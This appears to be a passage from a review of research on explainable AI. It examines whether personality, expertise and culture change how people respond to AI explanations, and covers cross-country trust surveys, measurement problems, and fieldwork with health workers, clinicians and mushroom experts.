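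*Deal or No Deal* shows why measuring risk aversion would matter. Late in the game, the bank may offer up to 90% of the average value of the remaining suitcases. If the last two hold $1,000 and $400,000, the average is $200,500, and the bank might offer about $180,000. An adviser that aims for the highest average winnings would recommend refusing. A risk-averse player may understand this advice perfectly and still take the $180,000, because ending up with $1,000 would be much worse. The researcher would count this as rejected advice, just like a decision based on a misunderstanding.

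An explanation could then widen the gap between cautious and bolder players. The complex explanation in Wienrich and colleagues' experiment showed the largest gain and loss that might follow from waiting for the next offer. A cautious player might look mainly at the loss and a bolder one at the gain. Their reactions could cancel out in the average, which is one of many possible reasons the researchers found no change in how often people rejected advice. The players received course credit for their time, so they had less reason to be cautious than someone with $180,000 at stake.

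A direct test would first measure people's risk aversion, for example by offering them real choices between a guaranteed sum and a gamble, and then randomly assign them to receive advice with or without an explanation. Some tasks should have a right answer that doesn't depend on a person's attitude to risk, so that researchers can tell cautious preferences from mistakes.

### Should explanations be personalised?

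Nimmo and colleagues doubt that researchers should pursue explanations tailored to personality. They argue that researchers keep studying these characteristics partly because the data are easy to get, often from the recruitment website. Users are unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire for a system they will use once. Even if an old person or someone who scores high on openness needs a different explanation, nobody yet knows how to design it. Nimmo and colleagues would first establish the needs of larger groups such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators.

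Khadar and colleagues think the problem lies in the measurements. They point out that characteristics have mattered more in studies where explanations teach people or tell them why they see a recommendation, as in Conati and colleagues' tutoring system, than in those where people use explanations to make decisions. They want researchers to keep these purposes separate, use validated measures and follow people over time. They also suggest recording what users do with explanations, as streaming services record what people watch, instead of relying on a few fixed traits.

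People seem to prefer different kinds of explanation. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed lay participants written scenarios about AI decisions, such as a retired woman who is refused a home-renovation loan. Participants rated six kinds of explanation, which compared the applicant with, for example, her own past, a hypothetical version of herself or other applicants. No single kind suited everyone best, and ratings depended on participants' characteristics and on the type of decision. But the decisions had already been made about someone, so participants had no advice to accept or reject. A designer could use such results to offer people an explanation they like, but not to reduce over-reliance.

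Moderation alone doesn't justify personalising explanations, though both sides of the dispute tend to treat it as if it did. In the sample-size example, the explanation had an effect of 0.5 on one group and 0.3 on the other. If the effect is a benefit, both groups should get the explanation, and there is no reason to personalise. Personalising helps only if the best choice differs between people, for instance because a chart helps some and misleads others, or because one group does better with a chart and another with similar cases. To show this, a study has to compare the options within each group, which takes even more participants than finding that the groups differ.

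Weak correlations are also of little use for sorting individuals. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.23 with how much people benefit from an explanation, which is about the smallest correlation that a study of 149 people can reliably detect. A system that gave the explanation only to people in the upper half of the trait would correctly predict whether someone was in the upper half for benefit about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. So the effects that these studies probably missed could matter for theory and still not justify asking users to fill in a questionnaire. Nimmo and colleagues have the stronger case on this practical point, even though their experiment does not show that people respond to explanations in the same way.

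Tailoring explanations to people's backgrounds has not worked much better. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot explained its arguments to some participants with terms and analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The tailoring did not detectably change their decisions. When the chatbot's tone was neutral, tailoring made it less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. The analogies may have weakened the argument by making the answers longer without adding anything about flood barriers.

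Khadar and colleagues' proposal to learn from behaviour is more promising, because a system could observe which errors a person misses instead of guessing from a personality score. The system would need many decisions whose correct answers eventually become known. A bank, for example, finds out whether applicants would repay only if it approves their loans.

A simpler option is to let people open an explanation when they want one, which requires no questionnaire. But the music experiments suggest that need for cognition may matter most in this arrangement, and the people who least enjoy checking advice may never open an explanation.

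## Comparisons between countries

A bank that has tested a lending tool in Germany may also want to use it in South Korea. South Koreans may trust AI more than Germans do, prefer another kind of explanation, or change their decisions by a different amount when they see the same explanation. Only the last of these differences is moderation. If C in the earlier equation is 0 for Germans and 1 for South Koreans, b2 is the gap in trust between the two groups when they see advice alone, and b3 is the difference in the explanation's effect. Neither coefficient measures a difference in preferences, because people can like an explanation without relying on the AI any more or less.

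### Trust in AI

Trust is the easiest of these to compare because it takes only a survey. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes several earlier surveys, including one in which Kelley and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in eight countries for their views on AI. Americans, Canadians and Australians mostly expressed worry, while excitement was more common in India, Brazil and Nigeria. South Koreans stood out for emphasising how useful AI would be.

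Brauner and colleagues then surveyed 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. Each participant rated 15 statements, from a pool of 71, about what AI might do in the next decade. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, and the two groups also weighed benefits and risks differently. The Germans' overall views depended much more on perceived benefits (coefficient 0.715) than on perceived risks (−0.337), while in China the two mattered about equally (0.484 and −0.463). An earlier comparison by Sindermann and colleagues found greater acceptance of AI in China than in Germany but no matching difference in fear. The size of a gap between countries can therefore depend on whether researchers ask about acceptance or fear.

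Countries that share a language can also differ. In *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026), computing students rated six statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.24 in Jordan, 3.20 in Kuwait and 2.93 in Saudi Arabia. The gap between Jordan and Saudi Arabia is nearly 0.4 of a standard deviation, which a theory about East and West would not predict. Saudi men's and women's ratings also differed noticeably, so the Saudi average depends partly on how many of each took the survey.

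People in different countries may trust a system to different degrees but still respond similarly to its design. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports a study of chatbots in four countries. Levels of trust differed between some of the countries. Across the whole sample, companion-like behaviour by a chatbot slightly lowered both emotional trust and trust in the chatbot's competence, and these effects were similar to those in an earlier American sample. They are averages over the four countries, so one country could still be an exception.

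### Which explanations people prefer

*Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (Kopecka, Such and colleagues, 2024) examines software agents that act on beliefs and goals and can explain an action by citing either. For example, a shopping assistant that orders eggs could cite its goal of having everything ready for pancakes or its belief that there are no eggs left. The study's scenarios involved diabetes, a firefighter, pancakes and shopping.

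Holistic thinkers, who pay more attention to context and relationships, tended to prefer goal explanations. Analytic thinkers, who focus more on separate objects and their properties, tended to prefer belief explanations. Gender, religious beliefs, education and political party also predicted preferences.

The study links preferences to thinking style rather than to country, so it doesn't show that Chinese users want goal explanations, even though psychologists often describe East Asians as more holistic and Westerners as more analytic. Even if the link held everywhere, the difference between countries could be small. Suppose that 60% of holistic thinkers and 40% of analytic thinkers prefer goal explanations, and that holistic thinkers make up 60% of one country and 40% of another. Then 52% of people in the first country would prefer goal explanations, compared with 48% in the second. A designer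 who chose explanations by country would give nearly half the users in each country the kind they don't prefer.

Goals and beliefs are both inner states, so Peters and Carman would class explanations based on either as internalist. The study does not show whether holistic thinkers would prefer explanations based on roles, rules or circumstances.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared 246 people in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Participants imagined using AI for a medical diagnosis, a bank loan or a university course, then chose between two AI systems 11 times. Each system was described by four ethical principles from a list of 11. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much weight people give to each principle.

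Participants gave the most weight overall to privacy, fairness and transparency, but the weights varied by country and by use. Transparency included telling people that an AI system is in use as well as explaining it, so participants in a country that gave it more weight may have cared more about being told than about getting explanations. The experiment also wasn't designed to test which kind of explanation people want. And 47% of participants belonged to a group with no strong preference for any principle except responsibility, so a country's average weight for transparency depends partly on how many of them are in its sample.

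Making people choose avoids the problem that some of them give high ratings to everything, but it creates another one. Choice experiments usually assume that the probability of choosing system A over system B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(V_A − V_B)))

The value people place on a system is the total weight of its principles. When researchers estimate these weights from people's choices, each estimate is the true weight multiplied by how consistently people choose the system they value more. Suppose transparency has a true weight of 0.6 and sustainability 0.2 in two countries, but people in the second choose half as consistently, perhaps because they are paying less attention. If the estimates in the first country match the true weights, those in the second will be 0.3 and 0.1, and people there will seem to care half as much about transparency. The ratio between the two principles is three to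 one in both countries, so ratios are safer to compare than the estimated weights.

### Whether the same explanation has different effects

In *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, Said, Kang and Potinteu tested an explanation with 297 people from Germany and South Korea. They studied a chatbot called ExplainitAI, based on OpenAI's GPT-4. They used quota samples, recruiting set numbers of people from chosen groups, such as age bands. The chatbot's topics included health, entertainment and contested social questions such as migration. They also varied "contextual information", which they treat as one dimension of explainability.

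The Korean participants reported more trust, had a better experience with the chatbot and were more inclined to see AI as an opportunity. People trusted the chatbot less on contested topics than on health or entertainment. The difference in trust between the countries is not by itself evidence of moderation.

On moderation itself, Said and colleagues report that country, content and explainability interacted in shaping people's perceptions. Country does therefore seem to have affected how people responded to the extra information, at least on some topics. Their summary gives neither the size nor the direction of the interactions, which matters because an interaction among three things can take many forms. Here is one, with invented effects of the extra information on trust:

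| Topic | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Migration | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | +0.15 | +0.15 |

In this example, the information raises trust by the same amount on average in South Korea and Germany, but on different topics. This result would not justify adding the information everywhere in South Korea and nowhere in Germany.

The sample is also small for this purpose. If each person saw only one version of the chatbot, the formula from the last section implies that the information's effect would have to differ between countries by about 0.65 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person also saw only one of two topics, that difference would have to change by about 1.3 standard deviations between topics for the study to have the same chance of detecting the change. Interactions that reach significance in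 a study this small tend to be overestimated. Showing each person several topics would help, but the result would still need replication.

Even a well-established interaction in this experiment would concern people's perceptions, not their reliance on the chatbot.

Research on other chatbot features doesn't settle whether to expect differences between countries. *CompanionSim* found broadly similar effects across its samples, whereas *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) found that a more humanlike design made people see AI as more human, but its effects on engagement and trust varied around the world. Both studies concern chatbots that behave like people, so they give a bank little evidence about how people in different countries would use a SHAP chart.

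### Translation

Carroll and colleagues used back-translation to check their German and Chinese materials. In this method, one person translates the English text, another translates the result back into English, and the researchers compare the two English versions. They revised and rechecked the materials wherever the versions differed too much. For the German text, they also had to decide how to handle gender, because many German nouns for people are masculine or feminine.

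This method is good at catching changes of meaning but may miss changes of tone. A German translation can sound more official than the English original and still translate back into good English. In an experiment on explanations, a change of tone affects both the explanations and the questions participants answer. If a loan explanation sounds authoritative in German and friendly in Korean, a difference in its effect between the two groups may come from the wording.

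Chatbots make countries harder to compare because they may give different answers to people in different countries. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). When the questions were in English, the average score was 4.40 for users who claimed to be from Germany and 3.77 for users who claimed to be from South Korea.

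The models that scored the advice were also given the user's country, which may account for some of the gap. With the user's country held constant, asking in the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. Researchers who let a chatbot answer freely in German and Korean may therefore be testing two different sets of explanations. They can avoid this by having the chatbot write the explanations in advance and checking that both versions give the same reasons.

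### Rating habits and what a trust scale measures

People in different countries may use a rating scale differently even when they feel the same way. Some agree readily with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, and others avoid the ends of the scale. A simple model is

observed rating = a + m × true trust

Agreeing readily raises a, and avoiding the ends makes m smaller. Suppose that an explanation raises true trust from 3.0 to 3.6 in three countries that differ only in these habits:

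| Habit | Advice alone | With explanation | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (a = 0, m = 1) | 3.0 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| Agreeing readily (a = 0.5, m = 1) | 3.5 | 4.1 | +0.6 |
| Avoiding the ends (a = 1.5, m = 0.5) | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |

A tendency to agree with survey statements makes people look more trusting than they are, but this bias cancels out when researchers subtract trust ratings given without an explanation from those given with one. A study can therefore measure an explanation's effect correctly even if its comparison of trust between countries is wrong. Avoiding the ends of the scale is a bigger problem for studying whether culture changes that effect, because it shrinks the difference between ratings and can make the same explanation look half as effective.

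The Korean participants' higher trust in ExplainitAI could partly reflect a habit of agreeing with statements, but could just as well be real. Researchers could check by having people rate things unrelated to AI, or by including statements where agreement indicates distrust. They could also measure reliance, because whether someone follows the advice doesn't depend on how they use a five-point scale.

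A more basic question is whether a scale measures the same attitude in each country (measurement equivalence). To compare an explanation's effect on trust, researchers need evidence that each statement is equally closely tied to trust in both countries, meaning that m in the model is the same. To compare levels of trust, they also need evidence that equally trusting people in the two countries would give the same answers, so a must be the same too.

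Statements about trust in AI can easily fail these tests. Someone who reads "AI systems are safe to use" may think about whether the software works, or about whether the law would protect them if it didn't. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey of 17 countries in which trust in AI depended heavily on institutional safeguards. If Germans think of data protection law when they answer and Koreans think of the software's quality, their averages are not comparable. An explanation of the software's reasoning would also probably change the Koreans' answers more.

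Carroll and colleagues measured attitudes to AI with four questions whose internal consistency was 0.864 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This high value shows that people in the sample as a whole answered the four questions in similar ways, but the questions could still have meant something slightly different in China and Germany.

### Who takes part in each country

Carroll and colleagues recruited their American, German and Australian participants on Prolific and their Chinese participants on Credamo. Different platforms can attract different kinds of people, and these samples differed in age. The Americans were 42.0 years old on average and the Chinese participants 32.5. About 31% of the Americans were 50 or older, compared with 11% of the Chinese participants and 7% of the Germans.

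An age gap like this can look like a cultural difference. In *CompanionSim*, older people in the four-country sample reported less trust in chatbots. Brauner and colleagues describe a survey of 20 countries in which age, gender and education were the main predictors of attitudes to AI, and younger people were more positive. If the same holds elsewhere, a younger Chinese sample will report more trust than an older American one even if Chinese and American people of the same age report equal trust.

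Researchers can adjust for age statistically, but Carroll and colleagues had only 23 Chinese and 17 German participants aged 50 or over, so any estimate for older people in those countries would be rough. Quotas are better because they set the mix of participants in advance, but they balance only the characteristics that researchers choose. Two samples with the same mix of ages may still differ in how often people use chatbots, and neither is likely to include many people outside the online population, such as community health workers in India.

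Some comparisons use samples that don't represent any one country. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reports an experiment on how people use advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human. The researchers ran it in the United States and repeated it in the United Kingdom and "Asia". The Asian sample included people from India, China, Vietnam, the Philippines, Pakistan, Indonesia and South Korea, and was somewhat better educated than the American one. If the Asian sample responded differently to the labels, the researchers couldn't attribute the difference to a particular country or culture.

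The tasks could also confound comparisons between countries. Participants identified the period of a work of art or decided whether a text was sarcastic. Sarcasm is harder to recognise in a second language, which also makes it harder to judge whether advice about it is right. If participants working in a second language follow the advice more often, the reason may be their command of the language, which is closer to domain expertise than to culture.

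### Country as a stand-in for culture

Even if researchers solved all of these problems, a difference between countries could still have causes other than culture. Brauner and colleagues point out that differences in attitudes in Kelley's survey of eight countries could reflect culture or economic conditions. News coverage may matter too, and they cite research showing that Chinese media present AI mostly positively, while German media are more cautious about privacy and fake content.

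One response is to score each country on the cultural trait of interest. Jeripity Venkata did this for individualism with data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), South Korea scored 3.33, Germany 3.38, the United States 3.52 and Japan 4.07.

If these scores were sound, they would count against a popular reading of the ExplainitAI result, in which Koreans trust AI more because they are more collectivist. Two countries that are equally individualist can't differ in trust because of individualism. But each country's score turns out to be the plain average of five survey items:

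| Item, as labelled in the paper | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 3.41 | 3.19 |
| Gender roles | 2.09 | 3.13 |
| Divorce | 2.35 | 3.67 |
| Obedience | 5.00 | 2.65 |
| Religion | 4.06 | 4.01 |
| Average | 3.38 | 3.33 |

The countries have similar individualism scores only because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. South Korea would score clearly higher without the obedience item (3.50 against 2.98), and Germany would score clearly higher without the divorce item (3.64 against 3.25).

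Similarly, Japan ranks as more individualist than the United States overall because it scores 5.00 on both divorce and religion, although the United States scores higher on authority, gender roles and obedience. The method counts low religiosity as individualism, but people can be secular and still put their families or employers before themselves.

The paper's description of the scaling is also doubtful. It says that 1.00 and 5.00 are the ends of each item's answer scale. Germany's 5.00 for obedience would then mean that practically every German gave the most extreme answer, which is hard to believe. More likely, the calculation set the lowest and highest countries in some larger group to 1 and 5. The scores would then show only where a country stands relative to others, and an item on which countries hardly differ would count as much as one on which they differ greatly.

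Some individual scores are also strange. Germany scores as more traditional than Nigeria on gender roles (2.09 against 2.40), and the United States scores almost the same as China on divorce (2.10 against 2.11). The item labels or the direction of scoring may be wrong, so anyone reusing the scores should first check them against the original questionnaire.

So the scores can't show that individualism is irrelevant to the ExplainitAI result, but there is no better support for the claim that Korean collectivism explains the higher trust. A better index of individualism wouldn't help, because with only two countries, any difference between them fits the result equally well, including experience with chatbots, confidence in technology companies and the quality of GPT-4's Korean.

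Separating these causes would take many countries. Jeripity Venkata measured how individualist the models' advice was for users from ten countries and compared this with those countries' survey scores. The correlations were 0.37 to 0.42 and were not significant (p = 0.23 to 0.29). A study would need about 47 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. Peters and Carman cite an estimate that collectivist cultures make up 70% of the world's population, so one or two countries can hardly represent them all.

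The bank could run the standard experiment, with an advice-only arm, on its own loan officers in Germany and South Korea. If the explanation helped in Germany and did harm in South Korea, the bank could remove it in South Korea without knowing why the results differed. It would need to know the reason only if it wanted to predict what would happen in Japan without running the experiment there.

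## Interviews and fieldwork

To find out why an explanation had different effects in Germany and South Korea, the bank could watch its loan officers use it and ask them what they think it means. Some might read the bars on Emily's chart as amounts of debt, a mistake nobody would think to test for without having seen it.

### Community health workers in rural India

Community health workers give vaccinations, family planning advice and care for mothers and babies in hard-to-reach places. Most are local women with a few weeks of medical training, and Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) expected them to come to use many AI systems. For *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 of these workers in Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorest states. All were women, with an average of 14 years in the job. Twenty-eight had no more than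 a high-school education. None used a computer, and most had never heard of AI.

Their task was to check a newborn for jaundice, which turns the skin yellow. The colour starts at the head and reaches the hands and feet in severe cases. Each worker photographed a yellow life-size doll with a mock app on an iPad. The app contained no AI. It showed a result the researchers had chosen beforehand, then simplified versions of LIME and SHAP explanations, both of which marked the parts of the body that had supposedly led to the result. The workers thought aloud as they looked at the screens, and the researchers asked them questions.

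Almost all the workers understood what the app was for, but few guessed that it looked at skin colour. They compared it to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, which also gives a result without reasons. Someone who sees the app this way has little reason to doubt it, and one worker said that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation contradicted what they knew about jaundice, workers tended to doubt themselves. Their q in the earlier inequality was close to zero, so even an explanation that made checking very easy might not have led them to check.

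The workers also thought the marks showed which parts of the baby had jaundice, when they were meant to show which parts had influenced the app. Jaundice affects the whole body, and every worker knew this when they weren't discussing the screens, but in front of the screens they said that some parts had more jaundice than others.

Other details caused further confusion:

| On the screen | Intended meaning | How one or more workers read it |
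|---|---|---|
| A grey face | The face had little influence on the result | The baby has dark skin |
| Several pictures of one baby | The original photo and the evidence for each severity | The illness getting better or worse over time |
| "95% confidence" | How sure the app was | A body temperature of 95°F |
| Pictures of different sizes | A larger picture meant more confidence | Children of different ages |
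| −0.000010 | A tiny negative influence | 10 |

The last of these was hardly the workers' fault, because the researchers had copied the numbers from an example in SHAP's documentation.

Okolo and colleagues revised the screens as the interviews went on, eventually replacing the colours with outlines and short captions. They write that this "drastically improved" understanding, but their detailed results describe only a few workers who benefited, some with help from the interviewer. The researchers didn't assign the versions at random, so the workers who saw the later screens may have been people who would have found such screens easier anyway.

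Despite their difficulties, the workers strongly wanted explanations. They hoped to learn more about diagnosing jaundice and to show parents that the app's result was not arbitrary. Two of them said that patients already trusted them more when they used printed pictures. The standard experiment leaves out the parents. An explanation that persuades parents to take a sick baby to a doctor could be valuable even if it never changes the health worker's decision. It could also make parents more likely to believe a wrong result.

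The workers may have held back criticism of the app out of politeness. Three researchers and a member of the local organisation that had recruited the workers attended each interview, and Okolo and colleagues acknowledge that their education and status put them in a position of power. The dolls were all yellow and the app always reported jaundice, so the study can't show whether any of the workers would have overruled a false alarm.

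### Designing explanations with their users

In *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI*, Okolo (2023) argues that researchers should design explanations together with the communities that will use them. She recommends workshops and interviews from the start, followed by tests in real settings with local organisations. She says researchers should also study what people expect of privacy, accountability and trust, and how caste, gender, age and religion affect who has power in a community. One of her examples is that people in some places share phones, while most software is designed for a single user. On a shared phone, an explanation that lists a patient's symptoms might reveal them to the whole family.

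Her paper makes an argument and reports no new data, but the jaundice study gives it some support. Before the interviews, the researchers showed the screens to staff of the local organisation, who knew the health workers well and warned that red would suggest danger. The researchers replaced red with grey on one screen, but then found that health workers associated grey with a lack of blood, a problem the staff's advice had not prevented.

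Translation also caused an unexpected misunderstanding. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" also means "prophesied", and one worker concluded that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would make the real one. Her misreading was safer than the belief that machines are never wrong.

Involving users shows designers what people understand and want, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions, because people may ask for something that makes over-reliance worse. The health workers wanted explanations partly to increase patients' trust in an app that the workers themselves already trusted too much. Designers still need to test a design that users helped create, including on cases where the AI's advice is wrong.

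### When clinicians look at an explanation

Clinicians with more training are more willing to disagree with an AI, and disagreement may make them want an explanation. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The staff tried a mock-up that showed three patients at low, medium or high risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus. A LIME explanation listed the factors behind the risk.

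Wu and colleagues conclude that participants mostly sought explanations when the AI's prediction differed from their own judgement. The evidence in their results is a comment from one participant, who said they might click for an explanation if they disagreed and probably wouldn't otherwise. The paper doesn't report how many others felt the same. This participant was also guessing about their future behaviour, because the risk levels in the mock-up were fixed examples, not real predictions.

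The guess is plausible, since disagreement is a good reason to suspect an error. But people who look at explanations only when they disagree with the AI will miss the cases where both make the same mistake. In the earlier example of yes-or-no decisions, the AI was right in 80 cases out of 100 and experts in 90. An expert would disagree with the AI in 26 cases and look at those explanations, but would overlook the two cases where both were wrong. Lay participants, who were right in 60 cases, would overlook eight of the AI's 20 errors. Both groups would overlook more if they tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

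*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried a tool that predicts which of four treatments a patient needs. One said that agreeing with the tool had increased their trust in it, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well".

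Explanations may also help clinicians who have not yet made up their minds. One of the invented patients was afraid of bridges and heights but had low total scores on the questionnaires the psychologists usually rely on. The explanation showed that the tool had used his "yes" to a question about phobias, an answer several of the psychologists had missed. One psychologist noticed the phobia from the chart of predictions alone. Everyone saw both the prediction and the explanation, so the study can't separate their effects.

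Explanations can also disagree with each other. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning of a patient's deterioration. Participants saw a correct alert for each of two patients, along with two lists of the main factors behind it, each produced by a different explanation method. For one patient, the first list began with the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and the second left it out.

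The disagreement did not bother participants much. They would take an alert as a reason to review the patient, regardless of the explanation. This makes sense if the alert only has to prompt a review, but a misleading explanation could do more harm if they used it to decide which test to order. On a real ward, conflicting explanations might be a sign of a false alarm. These interviews don't show whether clinicians would treat them that way, because all the alerts were correct.

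Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most to junior staff and matter less as people get used to a tool. Only two participants said experience affects the need for explanations, and the one quoted is a senior nurse talking about junior colleagues. Just three of the 14 participants had less than ten years' experience. The researchers interviewed each person once, so they could not observe whether anyone's need for explanations declined over time.

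Clinicians in all three studies wanted more than a list of influential factors. One HIV clinician said that if half of a patient's risk came from being unable to get around, they would deal with that first. Another would ask a social worker to look for housing if homelessness contributed to the risk. LIME can't support these decisions by itself, because it estimates only how each factor affects the model's prediction. If homelessness adds 15 points to a patient's predicted risk, finding the patient a home might reduce the real risk by 15 points, by much more or not at all. One of the Danish psychologists complained that the tool showed which answers mattered but not why.

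Participants also said the tools lacked information that they would normally use. The HIV staff wanted the model to take account of housing, money and family support. All five psychologists wanted the tool to use what patients write in their own words. They would let it send clear cases on to an interview, but not reject anyone or make a diagnosis. In Australia, ten of the 14 participants asked for information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, and seven wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional.

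### Learning from an explanation or testing the AI

Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, found that people's knowledge of a subject affected what they used an explanation for. They interviewed 13 mushroom experts and 26 university students in Poland. Participants looked at slides about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or not. The slides included SHAP and LIME charts, if-then rules and counterfactuals.

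The students treated the explanations as a source of knowledge about mushrooms, though not a sufficient one. Some trusted the AI so much that they said they would set aside their own extensive knowledge and rely on it instead. The experts compared the explanations with what they already knew. They all said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, and many criticised the data for leaving out features they would need to identify the species. The model was 99.97% accurate, but the dataset included artificially generated mushrooms, so this accuracy did not resolve their objection.

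The experts tested the data more than the model's reasoning. When a chart contradicted their knowledge, they stopped evaluating it and often talked about mushroom biology instead. Such a contradiction may have given them good reason to distrust the whole system, but it would not have helped them decide which predictions to accept.

The interviews may have exaggerated the students' tendency to learn from the explanations. The main question was what each slide told them about distinguishing edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, which encourages people to treat the slides as a lesson. Bobek and colleagues also acknowledge that the students may have been reluctant to criticise the material because teachers were interviewing them. The experts, who answered the same question by video call, had less reason to be deferential.

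The comparison with India makes a cultural explanation of the health workers' behaviour less convincing. Like the Polish students, the health workers hoped to learn from the explanations. They also read marks about the app as facts about the baby, much as the Polish experts focused on the mushrooms rather than the model. Their ideas about colour came largely from public health materials, and someone who uses a Fahrenheit thermometer would naturally read a number near 95 as a temperature. Culture may still have played a part. To find out, researchers would need to show the same screens to people elsewhere with similar schooling, training and experience of technology.

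### From interviews to experiments

These researchers all used purposive samples, choosing people for their jobs or knowledge. Such samples are good for discovering problems but poor for measuring how common they are. If 10% of users misread a chart in a particular way, a random sample of five people would have a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 35 would have a 97% chance. Kelly and colleagues cite a rule that five participants reveal about 80% of usability problems, but by the same calculation this holds only for problems that affect at least 28% of users.

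Several of the findings would make good hypotheses. To test whether clinicians look at explanations mainly when they disagree with the AI, researchers could record each clinician's first decision, show the advice and count how often clinicians open the explanation. They could then randomly assign clinicians to advice alone, an optional explanation or one that is always visible. The most interesting cases would be those where the first decision and the advice are wrong in the same way. Researchers would have to count these separately because the two reliance ratios described at the start exclude them.

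In an experiment with health workers, researchers could add one sentence to the jaundice app explaining that the marks show where the app looked, not where the baby has jaundice. Some workers would see the marks with the sentence, some the marks alone, and some only the result. The cases would need to include healthy babies and wrong results so that researchers could measure whether understanding the marks better reduces over-reliance.

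The mushroom interviews suggest a direct test of whether expertise changes the effect of explanations, building on Spitzer and colleagues' work on wrong explanations. Novices and experts would receive correct advice with either right or wrong reasons, and later judge new cases without help. If novices learn from explanations while experts check them, the wrong reasons should lower novices' later scores more than experts'.

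## Reviews of who takes part in explanation studies

Most published experiments couldn't run such a test because they recruit only one kind of participant. Researchers have reviewed who takes part in studies of AI explanations, where those participants live and how far the conclusions extend beyond them.

### Which countries participants come from

Peters and Carman, who called most AI explanations internalist, made the most detailed count of countries in the same 2024 paper. In July 2022 they searched three databases for papers that combined a term such as "explainable AI" with one such as "user study", and got 2,523 results. They removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, and added 14 papers they found through citations. This gave them 206 papers in English, each with more than five participants. The search went back to 2012, but nearly 95% of the papers dated from 2019 or later.

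Sixty of the papers (29.1%) reported recruiting on Mechanical Turk and 19 (9.2%) on Prolific, while 93 (45.2%) reported conventional recruitment. Ninety-nine papers (48.1%) gave no country or region for their participants. Of the other 107, 87 (81.3%) sampled only WEIRD countries, 9 sampled only other countries and 11 sampled both. Americans took part in 53 of the studies, Germans in 12, Chinese people in 5, Indians in 4 and South Koreans in 1.

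The share of all the papers that sampled only WEIRD countries could be anywhere from 42% to 90%, depending on where the 99 papers that named no country found their participants. It is probably nearer the top of this range, because authors tend to leave out the country when readers will assume it is the United States. Peters and Carman also cite an estimate that 80% of Mechanical Turk workers are American.

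This count used country as a proxy for culture because papers usually gave no other information about it. A student who had just moved from Beijing to Chicago would count as WEIRD, and an American engineer in Mumbai would not. The figures therefore show where researchers recruit more reliably than how participants think. In 193 of the 206 papers, Peters and Carman found no sign that the researchers had considered whether culture might limit their results.

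### Conclusions about "users" and "people"

Peters and Carman also classified each paper by how broadly it stated its conclusions. They called a paper "restricted" if it limited its conclusions to the people studied or the population they came from, for example by writing "our participants" or using the past tense. They called a paper "unrestricted" if it made even one general claim about "users" or "people", even if the rest of it was careful. They reasoned that authors revise a paper many times and would have qualified the claim if they doubted it. By this rule, 75 of the 107 papers (70.1%) were unrestricted.

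The rule is very sensitive to grammar. One pilot study concluded that users "are more interested in solutions to errors" than in why the errors happened. Peters and Carman's restricted version of this sentence changes only the tense of the verbs, and many readers would take the two versions to mean the same thing.

Longer papers are also more likely to break the rule, even when their authors are no less careful. If authors phrase 5% of their sentences about results too generally (an invented figure), a paper with 20 sentences about results has a 64% chance of containing at least one overly general claim, and a paper with 40 has an 87% chance.

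Two outside raters classified a quarter of the papers and mostly agreed with Peters and Carman (0.66 and 0.74 out of 1, corrected for chance), so people can apply the rule fairly consistently. But the rule can't distinguish authors who believe their results hold everywhere from authors who wrote one loosely worded sentence.

Peters and Carman then checked whether papers with broad conclusions had more diverse samples:

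| Countries sampled | Papers | Papers with a broad conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 (72%) |
| Both | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 (56%) |

They found no significant difference (p = 0.51), but they had little chance of finding one with so few papers in the lower rows. Papers with mixed samples were 9 percentage points less likely to draw a broad conclusion than papers with only WEIRD samples, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 39 points less likely to 21 points more likely. The 63 papers in the first row are better evidence of a problem, because each one combines a general claim with a narrow sample, which is a problem regardless of how the two groups compare.

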